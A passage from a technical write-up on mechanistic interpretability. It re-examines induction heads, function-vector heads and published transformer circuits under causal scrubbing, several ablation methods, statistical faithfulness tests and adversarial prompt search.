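- **Queries** should come only from the embedding of the current token. This recovered 51%.

With all three restrictions in place, the score fell to 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194 (0.213 − 0.35 × 0.053). The simple account therefore explained 0.019 of the 0.053 by which the induction heads reduce the loss.

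The combined score is close to the product of the separate scores, 0.90 × 0.79 × 0.51 = 0.36. The same is true of all the later versions of the hypothesis, to within about 1.5 percentage points. This makes sense if each restriction independently weakens the induction heads by some proportion, because a head needs a good query, key and value at the same time. Testing the parts of a hypothesis separately can therefore make it look better than it is, since three partial successes can combine into a poor result.

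### Refining the account

The researchers then used the scores to find what they had missed. This table shows the loss recovered for each version, using the same text and resample-ablation baseline. The losses in the last column are calculated from the percentages for all three inputs together.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.194 |
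| 1. Include the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.180 |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.173 |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.165 |
| 4. Describe what three of those heads do | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.167 |

The first refinement changed the form in which information reaches the induction heads. First-layer heads often attend partly to their own position, which changes the current token's vector in a predictable way. The induction heads learned to use this changed vector, so giving them the bare embedding disrupts them even though it identifies the same token. The researchers therefore let all the first-layer heads contribute, but took their attention weights from the other sequence. The induction heads could then use the first-layer heads' typical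 effect, but not the way those heads' attention varies with the text.

In the second refinement, queries and keys could use the current token and the two before it. In the Dursley passage, the tokens "D" and "urs" both match the earlier name, which is stronger evidence that "ley" comes next than a match on "urs" alone. The researchers tried other sets of positions and found that these three were the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect. The simple rule matches only one token, so this refinement changed the account of what the induction heads compute.

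The third refinement fixed a problem with heads 0.2, 0.5 and, less clearly, 0.1. These heads often attend to every copy of the current token so far. In the first layer all the copies have the same embedding, so this has the same effect as attending only to the current token. But when the attention weights come from another sequence, they match the positions of the copies in that sequence, and the head picks up unrelated tokens. The researchers left these three heads and the previous-token head intact when computing queries and keys. The score rose to 91%, but the hypothesis no longer included any claim about what the four heads do.

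The fourth refinement restored some of those claims. The researchers split the output of heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 into the output each would have if it attended only to the current token and whatever was left over, and took the leftover part from the other sequence. For the queries, this lowered the score only from 98% to 97%, so the description of the three heads was nearly right. For the keys, the researchers went back to the method of the second refinement, which again scrambled the previous-token head's attention. The score for the keys fell from 97% to 91%, and the overall score from 91% to 86%. The researchers preferred this version despite its lower score because it is more informative about the mechanism.

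The 89% given as the final result in the write-up's introduction comes from a fifth version in an appendix. This version allows for places where the previous-token head doesn't attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, the apostrophe takes up two tokens, and the head skips them and attends from "ve" to "I". The researchers wrote a short rule that classed positions as typical or atypical. A position is atypical if the previous token is part of one of several quotation marks or is "a" or "an", or if the current token is a period or "to". Attention weights could come only from a position of the same type, which raised the result for the keys from 91% to 94%. The researchers acknowledge that the rule is crude, because different atypical tokens make the head attend to different places.

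These percentages apply only to tokens chosen because induction tends to help there. The researchers report lower scores when they measured the loss on all tokens. They also devised each refinement after seeing where the last one fell short, so the higher scores come partly from a search for hypotheses that score well.

### What does 35% mean?

The researchers concluded that the simple account was "quite incorrect" for these heads. Yet when they described the experiment to some of the people behind the induction study and asked them to guess the score before revealing it, the guesses were roughly right.

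The disagreement was about what this implied. One of the Redwood Research scientists wrote that a score of around 95% would have inclined him to accept an explanation as basically correct, though he later admitted that he didn't know how to interpret such percentages. He thought people should treat explanations with lower scores as partially correct and ask how useful they were. He found it plausible that these explanations were already good enough for work on AI safety, but also that they were too incomplete to be useful at all.

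A member of Elhage and colleagues' team objected when people cited the result as evidence against the team's original paper. That paper described matching on one token as the minimal way to build an induction head, and also showed how a head could match longer sequences. The team member compared the result to learning that a neuron that seemed to detect golden retrievers actually detects floppy ears on several breeds. The first description was wrong, but the neuron still detects a single feature. On this view, the scrubbing experiment gave a better description of what induction heads do and did not show that they do many unrelated things. A Redwood Research scientist who had cited the experiment in that argument agreed that it probably didn't address the question.

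He was less willing to accept the simple mechanism as a description of the heads. When a researcher in another exchange defended it as a good example of what attention can do, even if it isn't fully faithful to the model, he replied that people should know it "isn't much of what those heads are actually doing". *Some common confusion about induction heads* takes a position in between. If an explanation can include only one path each for the queries, keys and values, the simple circuit is probably the one that recovers the most loss. But the model uses many other paths, and its author did not know whether the simple account was mostly true or only a small part of the truth.

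The first refinement raised the score from 35% to 62% by letting information reach the induction heads through more of the first-layer heads. Each query still used only the current token, and each key only the token before its own position. The standard story's rule, "match the current token with an earlier token, then copy what followed", therefore recovers 62% of what the induction heads contribute on these tokens. Its claim that one previous-token head and the embeddings carry all the information recovers only 35%, so the story leaves out most of the important connections in the circuit.

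### The case for in-context learning

Induction heads became famous for the claim that they might be the main mechanism of in-context learning in models of any size. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a text with the loss on the 500th. A larger difference means that the model benefits more from the extra context. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). It then rose sharply to about 0.4 nats, so the model typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

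Induction heads formed during the same short period. The researchers rated their own evidence for two versions of the claim, and were more confident about small models than large ones:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute something to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
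| Contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Some of the causal evidence came from changing the model's design. A one-layer transformer normally can't form induction heads because its keys lack information about the previous token. Olsson and colleagues supplied this information by giving each head an adjustable mixture of two keys, *m* × (current key) + (1 − *m*) × (previous key), where training sets *m* between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they had lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier. This shows that making induction easy is enough to produce the improvement, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms in larger models.

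The strongest evidence came from zero-ablating heads one at a time in models of up to six layers and measuring the loss on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. Ablating most other heads made in-context learning appear to increase. The measure of in-context learning is a difference between two losses, so it can improve while the model gets worse. The researchers think the damaged model becomes worse at ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens for in-context learning to help with.

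Olsson and colleagues' ablations were also milder than usual because they removed a head's output but preserved its influence on the attention patterns of later heads, including a previous-token head's influence on an induction head. The experiment therefore tested whether induction heads matter for in-context learning, but not whether the two-step mechanism explains them.

In models with MLP layers, some in-context learning could come from interactions between the MLP layers and the heads, so the researchers considered their ablations of these models only suggestive. They ran no ablations on the large models, partly because doing so was too expensive. They had also saved only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model during training, compared with 200 of each small one, which made it harder to tell whether induction heads and in-context learning appeared at the same time.

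Timing alone can also be misleading, because the sudden change might occur when a model learns to combine heads in different layers. That would produce induction heads, but also other mechanisms that need more than one head. Larger models have more heads to combine. Olsson and colleagues considered this broader change the most compelling alternative to their hypothesis.

One observation in the paper suggests that the measure misses much of what people mean by in-context learning. After the sudden change, a tiny two-layer model scored about the same as one with 13 billion parameters. The large model was better at predicting tokens at every position, but it gained most of its advantage in the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins. Since the two models scored about the same, the measure probably doesn't capture the ability that lets large models pick up a new task from a few examples.

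### Induction heads against function-vector heads

Most researchers now use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and the model has to answer a new case. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with another candidate mechanism, function-vector heads, which produce a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". Adding this representation to a model's activations can make the model do the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

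To find function-vector heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts for that task. The more this helped the model give the right answer, the higher the head's function-vector score. To find induction heads, they measured each head's attention on repeated random tokens. They took the top 2% of heads on each measure in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families.

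Induction heads and function-vector heads did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the other five. But the scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

Removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors, which could confound an ablation experiment. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the experiment both with and without the overlapping heads among those ablated. They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, replacing each head's output with its average over the task prompts, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with 10 examples in each prompt. For comparison, they ablated the same number of random heads.

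| Heads ablated | Effect on few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top induction heads | Larger drop than for random heads |
| Top function-vector heads | Larger drop than for induction heads, especially in larger models |
| Induction heads, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads | About the same as random heads in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing the top 2% of induction heads | Still a large drop |

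The third row suggests that earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from heads scoring highly on both measures. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two groups had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, but the gap grew with model size. The overall result also held under zero ablation and when the researchers replaced a head's output with that of another random head.

The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads. The researchers selected those heads for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, and induction heads for where they attend on random text. They tested the heads on different tasks from those used for selection, which rules out simple overfitting to particular tasks. But heads chosen for their effect on answers are still likely to matter more than heads chosen by attention pattern. A fairer test might select induction heads by their causal effect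 on copying.

Yin and Steinhardt also used the older measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large public dataset. This time, ablating induction heads had a larger effect than ablating function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, again with the overlapping heads left intact. The gap was smaller in larger models. The two studies therefore conflict less than their main claims suggest, because they measured different abilities.

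The newer results don't fully confirm the older claim. In the smallest models, neither group of heads affected the loss difference much more than random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found strong causal evidence in small models. Differences in method could explain this. The earlier study zero-ablated one head at a time and preserved later attention patterns, while the newer one mean-ablated groups of heads and spared those with the highest function-vector scores. In the larger models, induction heads had more effect than function-vector heads, but this doesn't show that they account for most of the total.

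Induction heads may still matter for few-shot learning because of their role during training. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through eight checkpoints each. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared much later, at around step 16,000, and accuracy continued to improve as they strengthened. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. The researchers saw no function-vector head turn into an induction head.

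Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, and that training replaces a simple mechanism with a more effective one. The heads may instead keep doing induction along with something else, and their induction scores may fall because their attention is now divided. Yin and Steinhardt think this is less likely, because ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. But some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, which their preferred explanation doesn't account for. They propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. Ablating heads in a finished model wouldn't show this, because a head that was needed to learn a skill may no longer be needed to use it.

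## Published circuits scored again with other ablations

Wang and colleagues got their 87% score for the indirect-object circuit by mean-ablating the heads outside it. One of the group later applied a simple version of Redwood Research's causal scrubbing to the same circuit, using 100 sentences. Every path in the circuit received the original sentence, and every other path received a sentence with the same template but random names. The experiment therefore tested whether the circuit included the right paths, but not whether the heads were labeled correctly.

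The author first let information pass through any MLP layer, because the original study had not examined those layers. The scrubbed model's average logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the original model's. A stricter version recovered 22%. It kept only the direct connections between heads in the circuit and limited which MLP layers could contribute. For example, the name movers' keys and values could use only the first MLP layer.

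Both results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. The author suspected that different names activate different structures in GPT-2 small. But with 100 sentences, the averages are uncertain by only about 6 points, so noise can't explain the drop from 87%.

The author gave two likely reasons for the drop:

- **Resampling destroys more than averaging.** Activations from a single sentence carry particular wrong names, while an average over many sentences favors no name.
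- **Paths are stricter than nodes.** When Wang and colleagues ablated nodes, each name mover still received the correct output of the induction heads, because both are in the circuit. The circuit has no direct connection between them, so causal scrubbing replaced that signal.

The author concluded that the explanation was not as good as the 87% made it seem, but did not think the new scores seriously undermined the paper's claims. The circuit was probably still one of the best small sets of paths for describing how the model does the task, but many other paths also mattered, and the author had no short way to describe them.

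One of the developers of causal scrubbing, who had helped respond to the paper's peer reviewers, was more critical in a later review. He valued the paper as one of the first attempts to explain a nontrivial behavior in a real language model, but he thought the circuit was probably incomplete and overfitted to the average logit difference. The circuit did much worse when he considered the size of the gap on each sentence, which stops errors in opposite directions from canceling.

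He also warned that an explanation can recover a high percentage of the loss and still imitate the model poorly. If random guessing gives a loss of 10, the model 2.1, and the explanation 2.6, the explanation recovers 94% of the loss. But a model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size might also have a loss of 2.6, so the explanation could be missing whatever makes the larger model better.

### Six choices in one test

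Miller and colleagues studied the effect of the method more systematically. They list six choices that researchers make whenever they test a circuit by ablation:

| Choice | Options | Original indirect-object test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, neurons or smaller features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges or paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled or noisy | Mean |
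| Token positions | All, or only some | Only some |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a run on an altered prompt | Damage |
| Where to intervene | The circuit, or everything outside it | Outside |

The last two choices can produce similar tests that aren't equivalent. A researcher can run the model on a normal prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit, or run it on an altered prompt and restore the circuit's normal activations. A good circuit should produce the normal answer in both tests. But in the second test, the restored activations can also reach the output through connections outside the circuit, so the circuit's score can include the effects of those connections.

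Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. One of them, the greater-than study, examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. It resampled whole paths at every token position, while the indirect-object study mean-ablated heads at selected positions, so the two circuits' percentages come from different tests.

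### What the choices did to the 87%

Miller and colleagues tested the same indirect-object circuit in a different way. They took the replacement activations from the same kind of random-name sentences as the original study.

| Change | Percentage of logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Rises to about 150% |
| Resample instead of averaging | Falls, though the difference is not statistically clear for edges |
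| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Falls |
| Average over more random-name sentences | Rises |
| Use only sentences that name the receiver second | Higher than when the receiver comes first |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Rises substantially |

The edge result is the most awkward for the original claim. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, but they tested it by ablating heads. This left in place connections that their diagram omits, such as those from the previous-token heads to the name movers, so in effect they scored a larger circuit than they had proposed. When Miller and colleagues tested only the proposed connections, the circuit's score exceeded the model's by about half.

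This complicates the earlier explanation for the low scrubbing scores. Resampling lowered the scores, as that experiment's author expected, but removing the extra connections raised them, so testing connections more strictly doesn't always make a circuit look weaker. The two experiments used different replacement values and treated paths differently, which may be why the circuit was too weak in one and too strong in the other. Neither result closely matched the model.

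The number of sentences averaged also matters, because mean ablation over a single sentence is the same as resampling from that sentence. The original averages used only about seven sentences per template. Miller and colleagues suspect that such noisy averages still push the model toward particular wrong names, and that a larger sample removes the information about names more cleanly. The original 87% may therefore come from a test somewhere between resampling and averaging.

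### How a good average can hide bad matches

A circuit that recovers 150% of the full model's performance must be missing parts of the model that normally lower its performance, so anyone who relied on the circuit would overestimate how strongly the model favors the right answer.

Overshoots can also cancel out shortfalls. Here is an invented example with two sentences:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Percentage recovered |
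|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Sentence 2 | 1 | 4 | 400% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 100% |

The circuit is wrong by 3 on both sentences, yet dividing its average score by the model's average gives 100%. Wang and colleagues calculated their percentage this way. Averaging the two sentences' percentages instead gives 225%. When a peer reviewer of the original paper raised this issue, they replied that the order made no difference because averaging is linear. That holds for subtracting one logit from another, but not for dividing by the model's score.

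Miller and colleagues found that real scores vary widely too. Under mean ablation, scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit was reasonably faithful on average but not on many individual sentences. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) that the most extreme scores are largely harmless. They score a circuit by dividing how much its output changes between a normal and an altered prompt by how much the model's output changes. They found that the worst scores tend to occur where the model's output hardly changes, which makes the denominator tiny. A ratio of logit differences can be inflated in the same way. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.5,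 the circuit scores 5,000%, although neither strongly favors one name over the other.

Tiny denominators explain the extreme scores better than they explain the ordinary spread. A few of them can't shift the scores of the middle half of the sentences, and the critical reviewer complained about the absolute gap, which involves no division.

Wu and colleagues also found that circuits can vary with the prompt's template. They identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject. The prompts fell into two groups by template, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. A single circuit for all 15 indirect-object templates may therefore combine several mechanisms, and it is unlikely to match the model equally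 well on every sentence.

### Docstrings and athletes

Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two other published circuits. One is in a four-layer attention-only model. Given the start of a Python function and part of its docstring (the text that documents it), the model must name the function's next argument. The researchers who found the circuit resampled the heads outside it, without distinguishing token positions, and measured how often the right argument had the highest logit. The circuit was right 58% of the time and the full model 56%, so the two appear to match closely.

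Resampling edges instead of heads gave much lower accuracy, while mean-ablating edges gave much higher accuracy. Keeping heads or edges intact only at the positions named in the proposed circuit also lowered accuracy sharply, which suggests that the circuit's activity at other positions mattered too. As with the indirect-object circuit, the published description was more specific than the version the researchers had tested.

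The other circuit, from Pythia 2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Resampling everything outside the circuit reduced accuracy to 0%, far below the score under mean ablation and below the one-third expected from guessing. Each replacement came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so resampling gave the model evidence for a specific wrong answer. Mean-ablating the whole model, by contrast, left accuracy at about 33%.

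The score of 0% is consistent with the original claim about this circuit, which was that the model looks up the sport there, not that the circuit contains every part the model needs to give the answer. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance under both methods, which supports that claim.

### Optimal ablation

The athlete experiment shows that ablation can remove useful information and add misleading information at the same time. Li and Janson call these effects deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), and propose a method to reduce spoofing.

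*Optimal ablation for interpretability* illustrates the difference with a model that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible model would give each answer a probability of 50%. If the component instead takes its activation from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer. Li and Janson measure damage by KL divergence, which compares the ablated model's probabilities with those of the intact model. The damage is about 0.69 when the information is removed and infinite when the activation is swapped.

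Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimizes the average of *L*(*M*(*x* with the component set to *a*), *M*(*x*)).

Here *M*(*x*) is the intact model's output on input *x*, and *L* measures how far the ablated model's output is from *M*(*x*). There is no general formula for *a*\*, so the researchers start with the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

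Optimal ablation uses a constant, which can't carry information about the current input, so it deletes as much information as zero, mean or resample ablation. It also never does more damage than they do, if the search finds the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants too, so neither can do less damage than the best one. Resampling chooses many values without regard to the current input, and their average damage can't be lower than that of the best single value. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra damage from the other methods to spoofing.

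The researchers ablated GPT-2 small's heads and MLP layers one at a time on the indirect-object task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. Part of the gap for resampling arose because the researchers resampled from sentences with different templates, and a position that holds a name in one template may hold an unrelated word in another. The scrubbing experiment and Miller and colleagues' tests avoided this kind of spoofing because their replacement sentences had the same template.

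Li and Janson then compared published circuits with ones they had found by automated search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did 29% less damage than the published one for the indirect-object task and 42% less for the greater-than task. Under the other ablation methods, circuits smaller than the published ones did 84–85% less damage for the indirect-object task and 70–84% less for the greater-than task. So the published circuits look close to the best possible for their size only under optimal ablation.

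Li and Janson count this in the method's favor, because the original researchers had chosen those circuits after careful study and had probably found the important components. But the test is supposed to establish whether the circuits are right. If the published circuits leave out important parts, a method that gives them better scores could be too lenient.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* acknowledges that the method may be too lenient, because the chosen constants might activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use. The researchers consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since keeping many spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. They also tested whether the constants alone could make any circuit perform the task. On the indirect-object task, random circuits of 400 to 500 connections had an average KL divergence of 2.72 under optimal ablation, compared with 0.18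 for the circuit their search found. The constants therefore can't make an arbitrary circuit work, but they could still help a nearly correct one.

The target used to choose the constant matters too. Li and Janson choose it to keep the ablated model's predictions close to the original model's, including its mistakes. *MIB*, which uses optimal ablation in circuit searches, chooses constants that help the ablated model predict the right answers. That target could favor a constant that corrects the original model's mistakes, which would be a problem for anyone trying to explain those mistakes.

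### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether published circuits chose the same answer as the model on each prompt, which kept errors on different prompts from cancelling out. They counted prompts that the model got right separately from those it got wrong. They also calculated the percentage of the average logit difference that each circuit recovered, but they set 0% at the result of ablating everything, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the original 87%.

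| Circuit and ablation | Logit difference recovered | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, mean | 95.6% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Indirect object, resample | 64.4% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Indirect object, optimal | 90.6% | about 100% | 10.0% |
| Docstring, mean | 101.7% | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, resample | 76.5% | 47.2% | 38.9% |
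| Docstring, optimal | 99.8% | about 82% | 42.5% |

The docstring circuit recovers almost exactly 100% under mean ablation, but it disagrees with the model on nearly a quarter of the prompts the model gets right. Its errors cancel out, as in the example with two sentences, but on a larger scale.

The indirect-object circuit captures how the model chooses the right name but omits most of what makes it choose the wrong one. The test allows only two names, and under mean ablation the circuit chose the right one on about 85% of the sentences that the model got wrong. With resampling, the circuit repeats more of the model's mistakes, but it also fails on about 9% of the sentences that the model gets right.

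The model often makes mistakes by narrow margins, so a small disturbance could reverse them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared these mistakes with right answers that the model had chosen by equally narrow margins. Under all three ablation methods, the indirect-object circuit still agreed with the model more often when the model was right.

They then searched for the missing parts by adding heads at particular positions to the indirect-object circuit, still using mean ablation. Adding 63 of these raised the share of the full model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, on a separate set of 26,000 sentences that included 225 mistakes. Agreement on the other sentences fell by 0.41 percentage points. In one case, the added heads changed the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers, and the circuit switched from "Sara" to "Courtney", the wrong name the full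 model had chosen.

A circuit could also reproduce more mistakes just by favoring the wrong name more often. In an earlier experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that shifting the logits toward the subject's name reproduced at least as many mistakes as some of their more elaborate fixes. The 63 additions did better than both such a shift and random additions of similar size, which suggests that they restored real parts of the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues treat reproducing mistakes as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

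### Worse circuits or different questions?

Miller and colleagues argue that the correct circuit depends on the ablation as well as the prompts, as it did with the compiled networks. They attribute much of the disagreement to this, rather than to the published circuits being worse than reported. A researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all should use zero ablation, or mean ablation if they take that step for granted and want to know how the model selects between the names.

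One reader of their work pointed out that mean ablation over ordinary web text would also remove the information that a name is needed, so a description of mean ablation has to name the dataset. Another thought that each sufficiently clear question has one correct ablation, and that scores vary mostly because the questions are unclear.

"Resample ablation" is an equally incomplete description, because resampling can make good scores easier or harder to get than mean ablation does, depending on where the replacement activations come from. In their work on sparse models, Gao and colleagues found good scores much easier to get when they swapped activations within matched pairs of prompts than when they used mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying. Good scores were harder to get when they used random values from the training data.

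Some researchers now report results from more than one type of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation. Comparing the results shows whether a finding depends on the replacement value, but not which value suits the question.

Differences in what the tests measure can explain why the indirect-object circuit scores 87% in one and 50% in another, but not every poor result. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its connections and token positions, so a test that uses both tests their own claim, and the circuit scored about 150% on it. Zhang and colleagues mean-ablated heads using random-name sentences, as the original study had, and the circuit still missed about 85% of the model's mistakes.

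## Comparison with random circuits and harder prompts

No fixed threshold determines whether a circuit's score is good enough. Wang and colleagues measured a faithfulness gap of 0.46 for the indirect-object circuit, but that number doesn't show whether a random part of GPT-2 small would have done as well. They also measured it only on prompts from the 15 templates they wrote. Later studies tested published circuits against random ones and on prompts their discoverers had not used.

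### Strict tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) proposed five statistical tests. Each test has a default claim, called the null hypothesis, which they rejected if results at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if the claim were true.

| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass, the null must |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random input, the circuit has a 40–60% chance of scoring higher than the model | Survive |
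| Independence | The model's score without the circuit is unrelated to the intact model's score | Survive |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge of the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant edge in over 90% of comparisons | Survive for every edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Fall |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Fall |

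The first three tests are strict because they compare the circuit with an ideal. To get irrelevant edges for the minimality test, the researchers added a random path to the circuit, assumed that it did nothing useful, and measured the effect of removing one of its edges.

They tested two compiled transformers and four circuits from trained models. For the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring circuits, they replaced signals on excluded edges with signals from a similar prompt with different names, years or arguments. For an induction circuit in a small attention-only model, they replaced the signals with zeros, as in the search that found this circuit.

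| Circuit | Inputs where it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | None (always equal) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test measures which score is higher on each sentence, but not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 too low on every sentence would fail, while one that scored 3 too high on half the sentences and 3 too low on the rest would pass. The test therefore can't detect errors that cancel out.

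Passing any strict test is also weaker evidence than failing it, because too little data can leave a false null hypothesis unrejected. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

The docstring circuit's pass is doubtful for another reason. The paper's main text counts the circuit as minimal, but an appendix concludes that it isn't, because fewer than half of its edges mattered significantly more than the irrelevant ones.

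Shi and colleagues tested how much of each circuit was unnecessary by removing edges cumulatively, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's edges and 50% of the greater-than circuit's without making either less faithful. All 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test, but each head needed only one favorable condition to pass. Some of the removed edges may be backups for edges that remained.

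Removing components one at a time can also make a circuit look minimal when it has unnecessary components. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the example of a network that outputs *x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are each 0 or 1. The proposed circuit has three components, which output *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₁. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of them output 1, so the two copies of *x*₁ cancel out. Removing any single component causes wrong answers, but removing both copies of *x*₁ leaves one component that always gives the right answer.

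### Random circuits as a baseline

The sufficiency and partial necessity tests are more flexible because researchers can choose which random circuits to compare with. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by tracing random paths from the model's input to its output until they had the desired number of edges. They made 100 and counted how many were less faithful than the published circuit.

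Suppose the published circuit wins 96 of the 100 comparisons. If its true chance of winning each one were 90%, the probability of four or fewer losses would be

*P* = Σ C(100, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(100−*i*) for *i* = 0 to 4, or about 0.024.

C(100, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* comparisons the circuit loses. The result is below 0.05, so the circuit passes. With 95 wins, the probability would be 0.058 and the circuit would fail.

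The indirect-object and greater-than circuits beat random circuits that had 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits that had 30%. The published circuits are clearly not arbitrary, but a large random circuit can do badly because it lacks a single important edge. If a behavior needed 44 particular edges, a random circuit that kept each edge with 90% probability would keep all 44 only about 1% of the time. A circuit can therefore beat nearly all random circuits and still match the model poorly, which is why the same two circuits could fail the equivalence test.

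If a circuit contains exactly what the task needs, a random circuit should be as faithful only when it includes that whole circuit. Shi and colleagues therefore estimated, for random circuits of different sizes, the probability of being as faithful as the published circuit and the probability of containing all of it. These probabilities were closer for the induction circuit than for the docstring circuit, although the two circuits had looked similar when compared only on faithfulness.

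In the partial necessity test, removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

The researchers then increased the size of the random circuits and found that removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the indirect-object or greater-than circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with those from altered prompts, but not with zero ablation. One possible reason is that replacing everything gives the model's ordinary answer to the altered prompt, while replacing only the circuit combines conflicting signals from two prompts. A large drop in performance after deleting a circuit is therefore poor evidence that the circuit contains everything the task needs, which also weakens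 the deletion test that Chen and colleagues used for completeness.

### Searching for the worst prompts

These comparisons summarize performance over a whole dataset, but Miller and colleagues found that scores vary widely between sentences. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which the circuit and the model differed most. They resampled the edges outside three published circuits, pairing each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, a million pairs in all. They measured the mismatch between circuit and model by KL divergence, which is 0 when the two match.

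The original indirect-object replacements changed only the names. The new ones could also change the place and the object, which shouldn't matter if the circuit works as described. For comparison, the researchers ran another million pairs matched in the original way.

| Circuit | Replacement prompt | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
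| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that answer a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 5.15 would mean a probability of 0.6%.

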